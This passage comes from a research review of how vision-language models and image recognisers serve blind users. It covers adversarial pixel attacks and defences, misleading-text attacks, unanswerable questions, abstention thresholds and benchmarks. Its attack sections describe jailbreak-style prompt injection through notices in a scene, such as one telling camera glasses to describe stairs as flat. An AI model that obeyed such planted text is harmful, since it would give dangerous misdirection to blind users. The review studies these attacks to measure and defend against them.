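| Sim-CLIP | 42.5% | 27.3% | 19.4% | 13.2% |
| FARE | 43.7% | 36.9% | 33.9% | 23.9% |

The stronger attack works against several accepted answers instead of one, and tries again on the images that survive the first round.

Keeping the question secret gives little protection. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, altered VizWiz images using ten random questions unrelated to the images. Accuracy on the real questions fell from 33.1% to 10.7%, close to the 10.5% reached when the attack used the real question.

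Attacks are much harder without access to the model. On a set of web images, Zhang and colleagues cut InstructBLIP's accuracy from 78.0% to 44.9%. When they prepared the images on versions of InstructBLIP and showed them to LLaVA, which has a different image encoder, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 78.3% to between 63.9% and 68.8%. Someone attacking Be My AI would have to rely on this kind of transfer or on trial and error, so the danger to its users is probably smaller than the near-zero white-box scores suggest.

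These models are also old and small. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020), which was motivated by visual assistance, had already attacked two even older models. The VizWiz images are realistic, but any conclusion about current apps is an inference from these results.

### What adversarial training gains and costs

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process:

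min over *θ* of [max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)]

At each training step, the software searches for a perturbation that raises the loss, then adjusts the model's weights *θ* to make the model answer correctly despite it. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that this search often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training.

TeCoA and FARE avoid most of this computation by briefly retraining a finished CLIP model on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues instead trained ΔCLIP on attacked images from the start, using a web-scale dataset. The table compares the encoders on ObjectNet, a set of images of household objects in unusual positions and settings. It also gives LLaVA's scores with each encoder on VizWiz and on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in images.

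| Image encoder | ObjectNet, no attack | ObjectNet, up to 4 steps | TextVQA, no attack | VizWiz, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CLIP | 71.7% | 0% | 46.1% | 54.1% |
| TeCoA | 39.6% | 13.1% | 20.4% | 55.7% |
| FARE | 43.9% | 9.7% | 27.1% | 55.4% |
| ΔCLIP | 63.3% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 52.2% |

FARE lowers the TextVQA score by 19 points, about two fifths of the original, while the VizWiz score rises slightly. One possible reason is that the right answer to some VizWiz questions is "unanswerable", so a model can lose much of its ability to read and still answer those correctly. A developer who checked only VizWiz could end up with an app that is harder to attack but much worse at reading text such as the labels on tins.

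ΔCLIP seems to avoid most of this loss of ordinary accuracy, but it is a larger model with different training data, which may explain part of its advantage. Malik and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because their encoder is the same size as standard CLIP and also had large-scale adversarial training on images and text. Without an attack, LLaVA's average accuracy on four question sets was 51.9% with this encoder and 54.5% with standard CLIP. Under the stronger attack, it was 25.9% with this encoder and zero with standard CLIP. On TextVQA alone, ordinary accuracy fell by 3.9 points with this encoder and 11.9 points with FARE.

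Adversarial training of the rest of the VLM raised average accuracy under attack to 30.2% but lowered ordinary accuracy to 49.4%, so the model still lost about two fifths of its accuracy when attacked. The same training reduced the ordinary accuracy of a VLM with standard CLIP from 54.5% to 36.5% and left its accuracy under attack at zero.

A defence that requires much less computation is to add random noise to each image before the model processes it. Malik and colleagues found that, under attack, an ordinary LLaVA with this defence performed close to the adversarially trained models, and it lost little performance on clean images. The noise moved the features of an attacked image back towards those of the original. The defence still worked when the attacker planned for noise in general, but Malik and colleagues don't claim that it would stop an attacker who knew everything about the system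 and adapted to it.

Some attacks try to make the model produce a particular sentence rather than any wrong answer. With pixel changes of up to four steps, Wang and colleagues made LLaVA with standard CLIP produce the attacker's exact words every time, including a false claim that financial markets were crashing. The attack never succeeded against the adversarially trained models at that strength. At 16 steps, it succeeded in 65% of attempts against FARE and 3.3% against the best ΔCLIP version. At 16 steps, the perturbations against the ΔCLIP models also began to contain written text, in the form of visible fragments of the attacker's sentence.

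### Stickers and written words

An adversarial patch changes a small area as much as the attacker likes, instead of changing the whole image slightly. The attacker looks for a pattern that misleads the model on average over many positions, angles and backgrounds. Lu's occlusion attacks caused errors by hiding evidence for the right answer, whereas a patch also adds evidence for a wrong one. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) cites several earlier demonstrations, including spectacle frames that fooled face recognition and solid objects whose printed textures made a classifier misidentify them from many angles.

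Ordinary text in a scene can have the same effect. *QuISE* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2021, in which misleading labels overrode visual evidence in CLIP's predictions. Later research linked this to the way CLIP's image encoder mixes written and visual concepts. In CLIP's training data, a picture of a tin with "sardines" printed on it will often have the same word in its caption, so training can lead the model to use the printed word to identify the object.

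A cook needs a model that uses text in the scene, because one that ignored writing would resist attacks that use misleading text but couldn't read a label. The model also has to determine whether the words belong to the object or are just near it.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how often misleading text makes models misidentify objects. Nine people took 1,162 photos of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". The researchers also made a copy of each photo with the writing covered in the colour of the note. The model had to choose between the object's name and the written word.

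| Model | Blank note | Misleading word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so this version of CLIP gave answers that matched the note more often than the object. Both LLaVA models use it as their image encoder, but the larger one was wrong far less often, which suggests that a stronger language model can partly make up for a weak encoder. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the misleading word lowered scores by 26 points on average.

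GPT-4o lost less than three points, and the proprietary models tested here have since been replaced, so current assistants may resist such notes well. The two-option format also makes the test harsher than real use, because it offers the written word as an answer. In a free description, a model could mention both the clock and the note that reads "taxi", and the listener could judge which matters. However, the objects were easy to recognise. The word might have had more influence if blur or a thumb had made them harder to see, but Westerhoff and colleagues didn't test that.

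### Instructions aimed at camera glasses

A model may also follow instructions written in the scene. For example, if a notice beside a staircase tells an AI to describe the way ahead as flat, the model may do so instead of reporting the stairs. Li and colleagues tested this threat using photos taken with AI glasses in more than 200 places. Two of their six scenarios, finding an exit and checking whether the path is safe, directly or almost directly involve blind people's needs. In the other four, the text makes the model refuse to describe the scene, use offensive words, or give a biased account of a person or event.

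Across 12 VLMs, the attacks succeeded in up to 96% of simulated tests and up to 60% of real-world ones. These are maximums, so a typical model or scene may be much safer. They also measure the models' answers rather than what a walker would have done. Someone with a white cane may well find the top step despite a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues built two defences, and both reduced the attacks' success on their images. The first reads the text in the scene, scores how suspicious it is and masks the riskiest parts before the VLM receives the image. The second looks for abnormal features inside the image encoder and weakens them. Genuine signs also give instructions, so a filter like the first could mask a real warning sign and put a blind user at risk.

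Attacks have worked on commercial smart glasses as well as research models. *Evil Vizier* (Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated attacks on four systems that combine wearable or mobile devices with language models, including Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. One of the attacks worked by changing the physical surroundings. These proofs of concept show that an attack is possible on a product blind people use, but not how often it would work.

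### Robots, powered limbs and obstacle warnings

Nobody seems to have published an attack test on Be My AI, Seeing AI or Lookout as complete products, or on the vision systems of prosthetic hands and exoskeletons. *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (2026) lists adversarial inputs among the threats to assistive systems and points out that in a robot they can endanger physical safety, but it analyzes possible attacks and does not measure their effects.

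For powered legs, the risk is inferred. *Review of Vision-Based Environmental Perception for Lower-Limb Exoskeleton Robots* notes that accurate gait switching depends on terrain classification. A classifier that mistook a floor pattern for stairs could therefore trigger the wrong step. But the wearer can usually see the floor, and a controller that requires the same classification across several frames might ignore a brief error.

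The most relevant robot study is an old one, *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017). It showed that almost imperceptible noise could mislead the object recognition of iCub, a humanoid robot. Its countermeasure let the system reject suspicious inputs instead of labeling them. Researchers have also used altered signs to fool the sign detectors of self-driving systems. A crossing detector for blind pedestrians may have the same weakness, but the driving results don't show how often it would fail.

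### How likely an attack is, and who would notice

A deliberate attack is unlikely in a kitchen. The attacker would need a motive, access to the cupboard and some idea of which model the cook's app runs. Blur and bad framing are common, so a developer with limited time will probably help more people by dealing with those.

The argument is strongest for pixel attacks and weakest for text, because text can mislead a model without anyone intending it. A reused jam jar may hold chilli powder, and a shelf label may describe the product next to the one in the user's hand. The sticky-note test therefore measures how a model handles everyday accidents as much as how it handles attacks. The argument is also weaker in public places, where one false notice at a station could affect every passer-by who asks their smart glasses for the exit.

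A blind user also has less chance of catching the error. A sighted person who hears "taxi" can look at the clock, see the note and work out what went wrong, while a blind person hears only a confident answer. BLV participants in Hong and Kacorri's experiment already missed many ordinary mistakes, and an attacker could choose a more plausible error than "taxi", such as reversing the direction to an exit.

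Sight doesn't always protect users from misleading text. Li and colleagues also tested text in languages the wearer can't read and faint fluorescent text that people tend to overlook, and the models read both. The extra risk to blind users, compared with sighted users, is therefore greatest for plain, visible notices, which are also the easiest to make. Misleading text deserves more attention in assistive tools than invisible pixel changes, even though pixel attacks produce more dramatic scores.

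### Objects designed to be easier to recognise

The same mathematics can help a model. Salman and colleagues reversed the formula and looked for the change that makes the loss as small as possible:

*δ*\* = arg min *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)

Unadversarial examples are objects or images altered to make them easier for a model to recognise. To make a sticker for a class such as "coffee pot", software pastes a pattern at random positions and angles on training photos of that class. It then gradually adjusts the pattern, but not the model, until the model recognises the photos more easily.

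On ImageNet, a patch covering 5% of the image raised a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy by about 26 percentage points on clean images and by an average of 31.7 points on images with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. Neither the patch nor the model had been prepared for those corruptions. In a flight simulator, a drone landed faster and more reliably on a pad with an unadversarial design, including in heavy simulated weather.

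They then printed patches on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to four household objects and photographed each object from many angles with a phone. With the patches, recognition by ResNet-18, a smaller network, rose from 22% to 83% for a toy racing car, from 22% to 44% for an eggnog carton, from 39% to 56% for a coffee pot and from 67% to 83% for a toy plane. The percentages are consistent with as few as 18 poses per object, so each gain is a rough estimate, but recognition improved for all four objects.

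A manufacturer could in principle print an unadversarial pattern on a tin, or a building owner could put one on a lift door, so that a camera would recognise the object from farther away or at a worse angle. Barcodes and other printed markers already do part of this job, but they need software designed to detect them, whereas an unadversarial pattern works with the existing recogniser. Salman and colleagues also cite research in which markers worked only at short range and lost accuracy at some angles.

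That is also its main weakness for assistive use. The designer needs access to the model or a close substitute, and a tin may stay in a cupboard for years while an app vendor replaces its model several times. A pattern tuned to the old model might not help the new one much. The tests used classifiers with fixed lists of categories, so they don't show whether a pattern could help a VLM tell one brand of beans from another.

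For current VLMs, large, clear printed labels may be more practical than unadversarial stickers. If a stray word on a note can mislead a model, a correct label on a jar should help it identify the contents, and later models will still be able to read it. Like a sticker, though, the label would be wrong if someone refilled the jar with something else.

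## Knowing when the image is not good enough to answer

A photo may show the brand on a tin clearly but leave out the expiry date. If the user asks for the date, the assistant should say that the photo doesn't show it. A vision-language model may instead produce a plausible date, and the user hears it in the same voice as a correct one.

A wrong answer is worse than no answer for someone who can't check it. After a refusal, the user knows they still need the date and can turn the tin, try another app or call a volunteer, but a wrong date gives them no reason to keep looking. Refusals are also inconvenient, since each one means taking another photo, and few people would keep an app that refused most questions.

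### How many errors users catch

Hong and Kacorri measured how well 12 BLV people could catch a recogniser's errors. Their app, URCam, named 15 household products, including pairs that feel alike, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. Each participant went through all 15 products twice and judged whether each label was right. URCam was wrong about seven times in 30, and participants caught 49% of its errors on average. They did not improve significantly in the second round. On average, each participant rejected fewer than one correct label.

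URCam could also respond "Don't know", and the participant then took more photos until it gave a label. In 119 of 216 recorded cases, participants turned the product to show another side, and they changed nothing in only 10. Even a refusal with no explanation usually led people to try something different.

The researchers also asked participants about apps they used regularly outside the experiment. In nine of the 20 pairings of a participant with an app, the participant never verified the output. One explained, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it". In six pairings, participants reported never encountering an error, but another participant said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know."

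Newer tools may also remove some of the signs people use to judge a photo's quality. One participant went by whether the text an app read from the photo came out garbled. A VLM can turn illegible print into a sensible sentence, so the user loses that warning. Garg and colleagues point out that most tools also give no confidence rating or alternative descriptions.

### Visible, missing or illegible

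A system that can't answer should ideally also tell the user why, because the remedy depends on the reason. The questions below come from VizWiz, and the replies in the last column are illustrative.

| Situation | Question | Crowdworkers' answer | Useful reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is visible | "Is this air conditioner on fan, dehumidifier, or air conditioning?" | Air conditioning | The answer |
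| The answer is outside the picture or hidden | "When is the expiration date?" | Unanswerable | No date is visible, so try another side |
| The picture is too poor to tell | "What type of soup is this?" | Unsuitable image | The label is in view but too blurred to read |

*VizWiz Grand Challenge* made detecting unanswerable visual questions a research task in 2018. Most earlier VQA datasets were built on the assumption that every question had an answer in its image. A few included irrelevant questions, which researchers had created by pairing good photos with unrelated questions. In VizWiz, the person who asked the question had also taken the photo and couldn't see whether it showed the answer. Ten crowdworkers answered each of the 31,173 questions and judged about 28% unanswerable. In the 2020 edition, the share was 27% in the training set and 32% in the validation set, according to *Vision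 And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026).

Image quality can be worse for the products that matter most. Garg and colleagues cite an analysis of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packages, in which only 46% of the photos were legible.

### Ways to abstain

With a confidence threshold, a system answers only if its confidence is high enough. URCam refused if its confidence in the top label was below 0.4 or if the entropy of its predictions was above 2.0. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the labels:

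*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the probability of label *k*. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all 15 are equally likely.

The confidence and entropy limits can both miss a near tie between two labels. Suppose URCam gives Coca-Cola and Diet Coke 50% each. The confidence of 0.5 and the entropy of 0.7 (1 with base-2 logarithms) are both within the limits, so the app names one of the drinks. That choice is arbitrary, and the user can't check it by touch because the cans feel the same.

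A threshold is easiest to set if the model is calibrated, meaning answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A VLM's confidence often comes from the probabilities of the word-pieces it writes, so a common phrase can get a high probability even when the image shows little of the object. Developers can measure calibration on labelled photos and correct it, but a correction fitted to sharp photos may not work on blurred ones.

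Another option is a separate classifier that takes the photo and question and predicts whether the question is answerable. The VizWiz competition scores such classifiers by average precision. The classifier ranks the questions by how likely they are to belong to the target class. For each question that does belong, the scorer finds the share of questions ranked up to that point that also belong, then averages these shares. If the questions that belong are ranked 1st, 2nd and 4th, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average is 0.92. Average precision measures the quality of the ranking but sets no cut-off, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers would reach a user.

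An answerability classifier trained on VizWiz learns to predict whether people can answer a question about an image, which may differ from whether a given model can. Garg and colleagues kept only photos in which people could identify the product, yet GPT-4.1 captioned a quarter of the flawed ones incorrectly. A classifier that matched human judgement perfectly would have accepted nearly all of those photos.

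A system can also ask the model the same question several times and answer only if most of the replies agree. This catches unstable guesses but not consistent errors. In the chair-counting test with a fixed camera, Claude 3.5 Sonnet miscounted some groups in all 100 attempts. Five attempts also take about five times as much computation as one.

The easiest method is to instruct the VLM to report when the image doesn't contain the answer. In the ORBIT tests by Karamolegkou and colleagues, this helped only partly and made two models refuse questions they could have answered. *TRAPSBench* (2026) concludes that VLMs encode internally when they should hold back from answering, but that their outputs don't reflect it. If that is also true for blind people's photos, a classifier that uses the model's internal state might work better than an instruction.

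### What a stricter threshold costs

Suppose a user asks 100 questions, 30 of which the photos can't answer. Without a threshold, the model answers all 100 and gets 65 right. The table shows what might happen as the threshold rises. Its last two columns show scores, where a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1 or 5 points, depending on the column.

| Confidence threshold | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals | Share of answers that are right | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 5 |
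| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% | 30 | −110 |
| 0.4 | 62 | 23 | 15 | 73% | 39 | −53 |
| 0.7 | 55 | 10 | 35 | 85% | 45 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 2 | 58 | 95% | 38 | 30 |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 removes 13 wrong answers and 7 right ones. Raising it to 0.9 removes another 8 wrong answers and 15 right ones. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, as it might when someone asks about the colour of a shirt, the best of these thresholds is 0.7. If it loses 5, as it might for a medicine, the best is 0.9.

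More generally, if an answer has probability *p* of being right and an error costs *c* points, the expected score for answering is

*p* − *c* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses *c* points and a refusal scores zero. If *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is above zero when *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). The system should therefore answer when *p* is above 50% if an error loses 1 point, and above 83% if it loses 5.

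The rule needs the true probability, so it gives the wrong cut-off if the model is badly calibrated. In this example, the model gives 23 answers with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9, but only 15 of them (65%) are right.

Plain accuracy, which counts refusals as errors, falls from 65% with no threshold to 40% with the strictest one, even though the user hears 2 wrong answers instead of 35.

### Videos in which the answer is missing

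*VisAssist* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 13,413 videos filmed by visually impaired volunteers. Each video lasts up to 15 seconds and comes with a question the volunteer spoke aloud. At least two annotators answered each question and recorded whether the answer was visible and, if not, why. The answer was visible in 90% of the videos, a higher share than in VizWiz, perhaps because a moving camera has more chances to capture the answer.

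Ten models answered the questions without extra training. A language model then scored their answers from 0 to 5 for correctness, detail and spatial understanding. The table gives the average scores of the four best models.

| Condition of the video | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer visible | 3.36 | 2.89 | 2.78 | 2.37 |
| Image vague | 2.90 | 2.53 | 2.62 | 2.50 |
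| Reflection | 2.83 | 2.77 | 2.47 | 2.00 |
| Part of the target missing | 2.72 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.36 |
| Too far away | 2.48 | 2.39 | 2.36 | 2.24 |
| Too close | 2.73 | 2.81 | 2.92 | 2.79 |
| Target covered | 2.95 | 2.69 | 2.74 | 2.54 |
| All videos | 3.30 | 2.86 | 2.76 | 2.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with every fault, and worst when the target was too far away. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL scored higher when the camera was too close than when the answer was visible. Only about a tenth of the videos lack a visible answer, and these are split among six faults, so some groups may be too small for differences of a few tenths to be meaningful.

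Gao and colleagues think models rely too heavily on context when they can't make out the target. Given a reflective surface, for example, a model tends to use the rest of the scene to produce a plausible but wrong interpretation. When the target is distant, a busy background also contains many misleading clues. An extreme close-up contains fewer, which may explain why these four models handled it better.

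The researchers conclude that current models can't distinguish missing information from poorly captured information, and that some give confident wrong answers as a result. The scores are consistent with that conclusion, but they don't separate refusals from invented answers, so they don't measure how often either occurs.

Information missing from one frame may be visible in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score fell from 3.30 to 2.86 when it was given only the middle frame of each video instead of one frame per second. A shaky video may show an expiry date clearly for only a moment, so a system that checks a single frame could refuse a question it could have answered from the rest of the video.

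Questions about distance were also difficult, even for the best model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.45 on questions that involved colour but only 2.54 on those that involved depth. An app could therefore use a stricter threshold for distances than for colours.

### Questions from daily life

*EgoBlind* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses videos that blind and visually impaired people posted of their daily lives. The paper reports 1,392 videos in its abstract and introduction but 1,329 clips in its description of the dataset. Of the 5,311 questions, 541 come from the videos themselves. GPT-4o drafted most of the others, and sighted reviewers edited them heavily. Blind volunteers rated a sample for relevance and proposed about 300 more. Models could use only the footage up to the moment of the question.

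The table shows the accuracy of three of the 16 models and of people on the test questions. It also gives the number of questions in the whole dataset.

| Type of question | Questions | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | InternVL2.5-26B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading information | 2,464 | 87.0% | 61.2% | 57.6% | 56.9% |
| Safety warnings | 1,260 | 91.9% | 58.8% | 57.8% | 54.1% |
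| Navigation | 751 | 83.1% | 52.6% | 47.7% | 47.4% |
| Other resources, such as someone to ask for directions | 395 | 96.6% | 62.4% | 50.3% | 53.2% |
| Tool use | 288 | 70.4% | 66.4% | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Social communication | 153 | 94.7% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| All | 5,311 | 87.4% | 59.3% | 56.0% | 55.0% |

GPT-4o scored highest overall of the 16 models but was 28 points behind people. The gap was largest for social communication, though that category has few questions. The 33-point gap on safety warnings is more worrying. All the blind volunteers who rated the question "Is it safe to cross the road?" gave it the highest score for relevance. A wrong "yes" could be fatal, so a system that isn't sure should refuse to answer.

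"I do not know" makes up 10.7% of the reference answers, because the footage was poor or the target was out of frame or had not yet appeared. Xiao and colleagues kept these questions to test whether models would decline to answer, but the scores by type combine them with answerable questions.

Refusing is sometimes the wrong response to a question with no direct answer. In one video, a user standing on a bridge asked how to get to the nearest bridge. The user needed to hear that they were already on it, but some models answered that they didn't know, and others suggested walking straight ahead or taking a boat.

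Prompting GPT-4o with instructions written for blind users raised its overall accuracy by only 1.2 points compared with an ordinary prompt, though its navigation score rose by 6 points.

The models' scores may also be somewhat too high. GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and on a sample of Gemini 2.0's answers it agreed with human graders 88% of the time. In 10% of cases it accepted an answer that people rejected, and in 2% it rejected one that people accepted. As a result, it put Gemini's accuracy on the sample at 44%, compared with the human graders' 36%.

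Nobody seems to have published EgoBlind scores for the leading models of 2026. *PAVE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides newer results for open models on the same videos, but it rewrote the reference answers and dropped some questions, so its scores are not comparable with the original ones. Twelve models without extra training scored between 27.8% and 54.4%. The best, InternVL2.5-8B, reached 67.0% after training on the rewritten answers. Its accuracy rose from 46.5% to 75.1% on safety warnings but fell from 75.4% to 62.3% on tool use. All the models still failed an example in which severe motion blur hid a hazard.

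Li and colleagues also gave three trained models the questions without any video. The models still answered 27% to 31% correctly, so a right answer doesn't prove that a model used the video.

### Whether the answer comes from the right part of the picture

Visual grounding is a model's ability to locate the part of an image that contains the answer. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (Azim, Borg and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on VizWiz photos in which people had marked the relevant area.

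Their method doesn't need access to the model's internal states. Software divides the photo into regions, and the VLM answers the same question repeatedly with different combinations of regions visible. If hiding a region changes the answer a lot, that region gets a high contribution score. The regions that most support the original answer form a mask, which the researchers compare with the area that people marked:

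overlap = area in both masks / area in either mask

The best results were 0.45 for Gemma3-4B and 0.43 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where 1 is a perfect match. Two masks of the same size with an overlap score of 0.45 share about 62% of their area.

These low scores may be partly due to the software that divides the photo into regions. Gemma's score was 0.30 with one segmentation tool and 0.45 with another, though some settings also changed. If a region covers only half of a label, the mask will be wrong even when the model used the whole label. Azim and colleagues therefore don't claim that the models ground their answers poorly.

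A reliable version of this test could help an app reject answers that don't depend on the label. It would have to be much faster, since the method took 17 seconds per photo on a server with four graphics processors, even with the quickest segmentation tool.

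## Whether specialised benchmarks reveal gaps that standard ones miss

Blind people's photos are harder to collect than web images, so a benchmark built from them should give developers information that a standard one doesn't. It could do this in three ways. Models could score lower on it, which would mean the standard benchmark overstates how often an app will be right. Models could also rank differently, so a developer who relied on the standard benchmark might pick the wrong model. Or the specialised benchmark could record kinds of error that the standard format can't capture, such as an invented expiry date.

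### How ImageNet, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet were made

ImageNet became the usual benchmark for image classifiers through an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that more than fifty institutions took part in the competition's first five years.

The competition's classification set has 1,000 classes and more than a million images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, describe how the set's creators typed each class name into several search engines and used that name as the proposed label for every result. Paid workers then looked at a grid of results for one class and ticked the images that contained such an object. They were told to ignore clutter and occlusion. An image stayed in the set if a large enough majority ticked it. The workers never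 saw the other class names, so they were not asked whether a different label would fit better.

Tsipras and colleagues had people relabel 10,000 of the validation images, which researchers use for testing. Of these, 2,156 showed objects from at least two classes, and in 650 of them most people chose a main object other than the labelled one. Models scored about 10 points lower on images with several objects, but the gap nearly disappeared when naming any object in the picture counted as correct.

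Single labels can also overstate a model's accuracy. Some photos labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, show a military uniform more prominently. Models still tend to answer "pickelhaube", probably because they have learned which label ImageNet gives to such scenes. This raises their scores but may not help them with photos from outside ImageNet.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the same validation images and damaged them with software. The result, ImageNet-C, has 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The objects and labels stay the same, so a change in a model's score comes from the corruption. The score for one corruption compares the model with AlexNet, a network from 2012:

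corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at the five strengths / sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five strengths

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruption types. On clean images, ResNet-50 has an error rate of 23.9% and AlexNet 43.5%, so ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors. Its mean corruption error, which is measured relative to AlexNet's errors, is 76.7%, so its lead over AlexNet is smaller on corrupted images.

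None of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C simulates a partly cut-off target, a rotated image or a finger over the lens. The benchmark therefore omits framing errors, the most common flaw in blind people's photos, which crowdworkers saw in more than half of the VizWiz photos that Chiu and colleagues labelled.

ObjectNet changes the scene instead of the image quality. To build it, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app randomly assigned the room, the object's rotation and the camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees), so a model could not rely on chairs standing upright in dining rooms. Workers also had to confirm that the photo wasn't too blurred. The researchers kept 50,000 of 95,824 photos, in 313 classes.

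Six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for the 113 classes the two share. The accuracy of one, ResNet-152, varied by about 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints.

Part of the drop also comes from testing networks on whole photos rather than on the target object alone. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew a box around the target in each of 18,574 ObjectNet photos and ran six older networks on the boxes alone. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole photos. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%, one of the largest gains. Borji also found some wrong labels, but estimated that even a gain of 30 points over the original results would leave accuracy on ObjectNet at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet.

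ObjectNet is closer than ImageNet to the photos a blind cook might take in a kitchen, because it uses phone cameras and odd angles and includes tins of food. But Barbu and colleagues dropped 52 kinds of object, such as golf clubs, for being too rare, and the same rule would presumably exclude a Braille notetaker.

### Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

A model that does well on difficult photos may simply be better at recognising objects everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use effective robustness to remove that advantage:

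effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy predicted from standard accuracy

To predict a model's accuracy under distribution shift from its standard accuracy, researchers plot the two accuracies for many ordinary models and fit a line.

Suppose ordinary models that score 70% on a standard benchmark score 40% on blind people's photos, and those that score 90% score 60%. A straight line through these scores predicts 50% on blind people's photos for a model that scores 80% on the standard benchmark. If that model actually scores 54%, its effective robustness is 54 − 50, or 4 points. A second model that scores 90% on the standard benchmark and 60% on blind people's photos has an effective robustness of zero, but the user is better off with it because it is right more often on those photos.

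A training method can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on the same images. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend checking both effective robustness and the change in accuracy.

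### A hundred classifiers on blind people's photos

VizWiz-Classification lets researchers compare results on standard benchmarks with results on photos taken by blind people. It dates from 2023, and its scores come from classifiers with fixed lists of labels, so they are not a guide to how current assistants perform.

Bafghi and Gurari started with 39,189 VizWiz photos, each with five captions, and searched the captions for ImageNet class names. They removed names that were ambiguous or that most people wouldn't know, such as particular dog breeds. They kept 15,567 photos in which at least two captions mentioned the same remaining class. Three workers then marked every listed object they could see, and a label counted if two of them agreed. Dropping classes with fewer than four photos left 8,900 photos in 200 classes.

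More than a third of the photos have several labels, and a model's answer counts as right if it matches any of them. This avoids the single-label problem that Tsipras and colleagues found in ImageNet.

The 100 models included 30 standard ones, 60 given robustness training or similar treatment, and 10 trained on much more data. For each flaw, the researchers plotted every model's accuracy on clean photos against its accuracy on flawed ones. The gap in the table is the distance, in percentage points, between the line fitted to those results and the line of equal accuracy. The last column gives the scores of VOLO, the best model overall.

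| Label | Photos | Gap across the 100 models | VOLO's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No flaw | 3,949 | – | 59.7% |
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 | 55.4% |
| Blurred | 2,528 | 6.0 | 56.9% |
| Badly framed | 3,755 | 7.5 | 54.7% |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 | 53.1% |
| Rotated | 1,112 | 14.6 | 49.6% |
| Obscured | 169 | 17.5 | 40.8% |
| Any flaw | 5,193 | 10.3 | 51.8% |

A rotated photo may also be blurred, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of each flaw. The gaps for dark, bright and obscured photos are also based on a few hundred images or fewer.

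Robustness training brought almost no benefit. Between ImageNet and blind people's photos, models with this training had an average effective robustness of 0.1 points, compared with 3.7 for models trained on more data. Even 3.7 points is small next to the overall gap of 35.8 points. Extra data also barely helped with image flaws specifically, since the models trained on it had an effective robustness of only 0.1 points between clean and flawed VizWiz photos. They apparently learned to recognise more objects and scenes, but they lost about as much accuracy as other models when the picture was bad.

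### How much of the drop comes from bad photos

VOLO scored 87.0% on ImageNet, 59.7% on VizWiz photos labelled as free of flaws and 51.8% on flawed ones. Of the 35.2-point drop from ImageNet to the flawed photos, 27.3 points also occur on photos with no labelled flaws, so the flaws seem to account for only the other 7.9.

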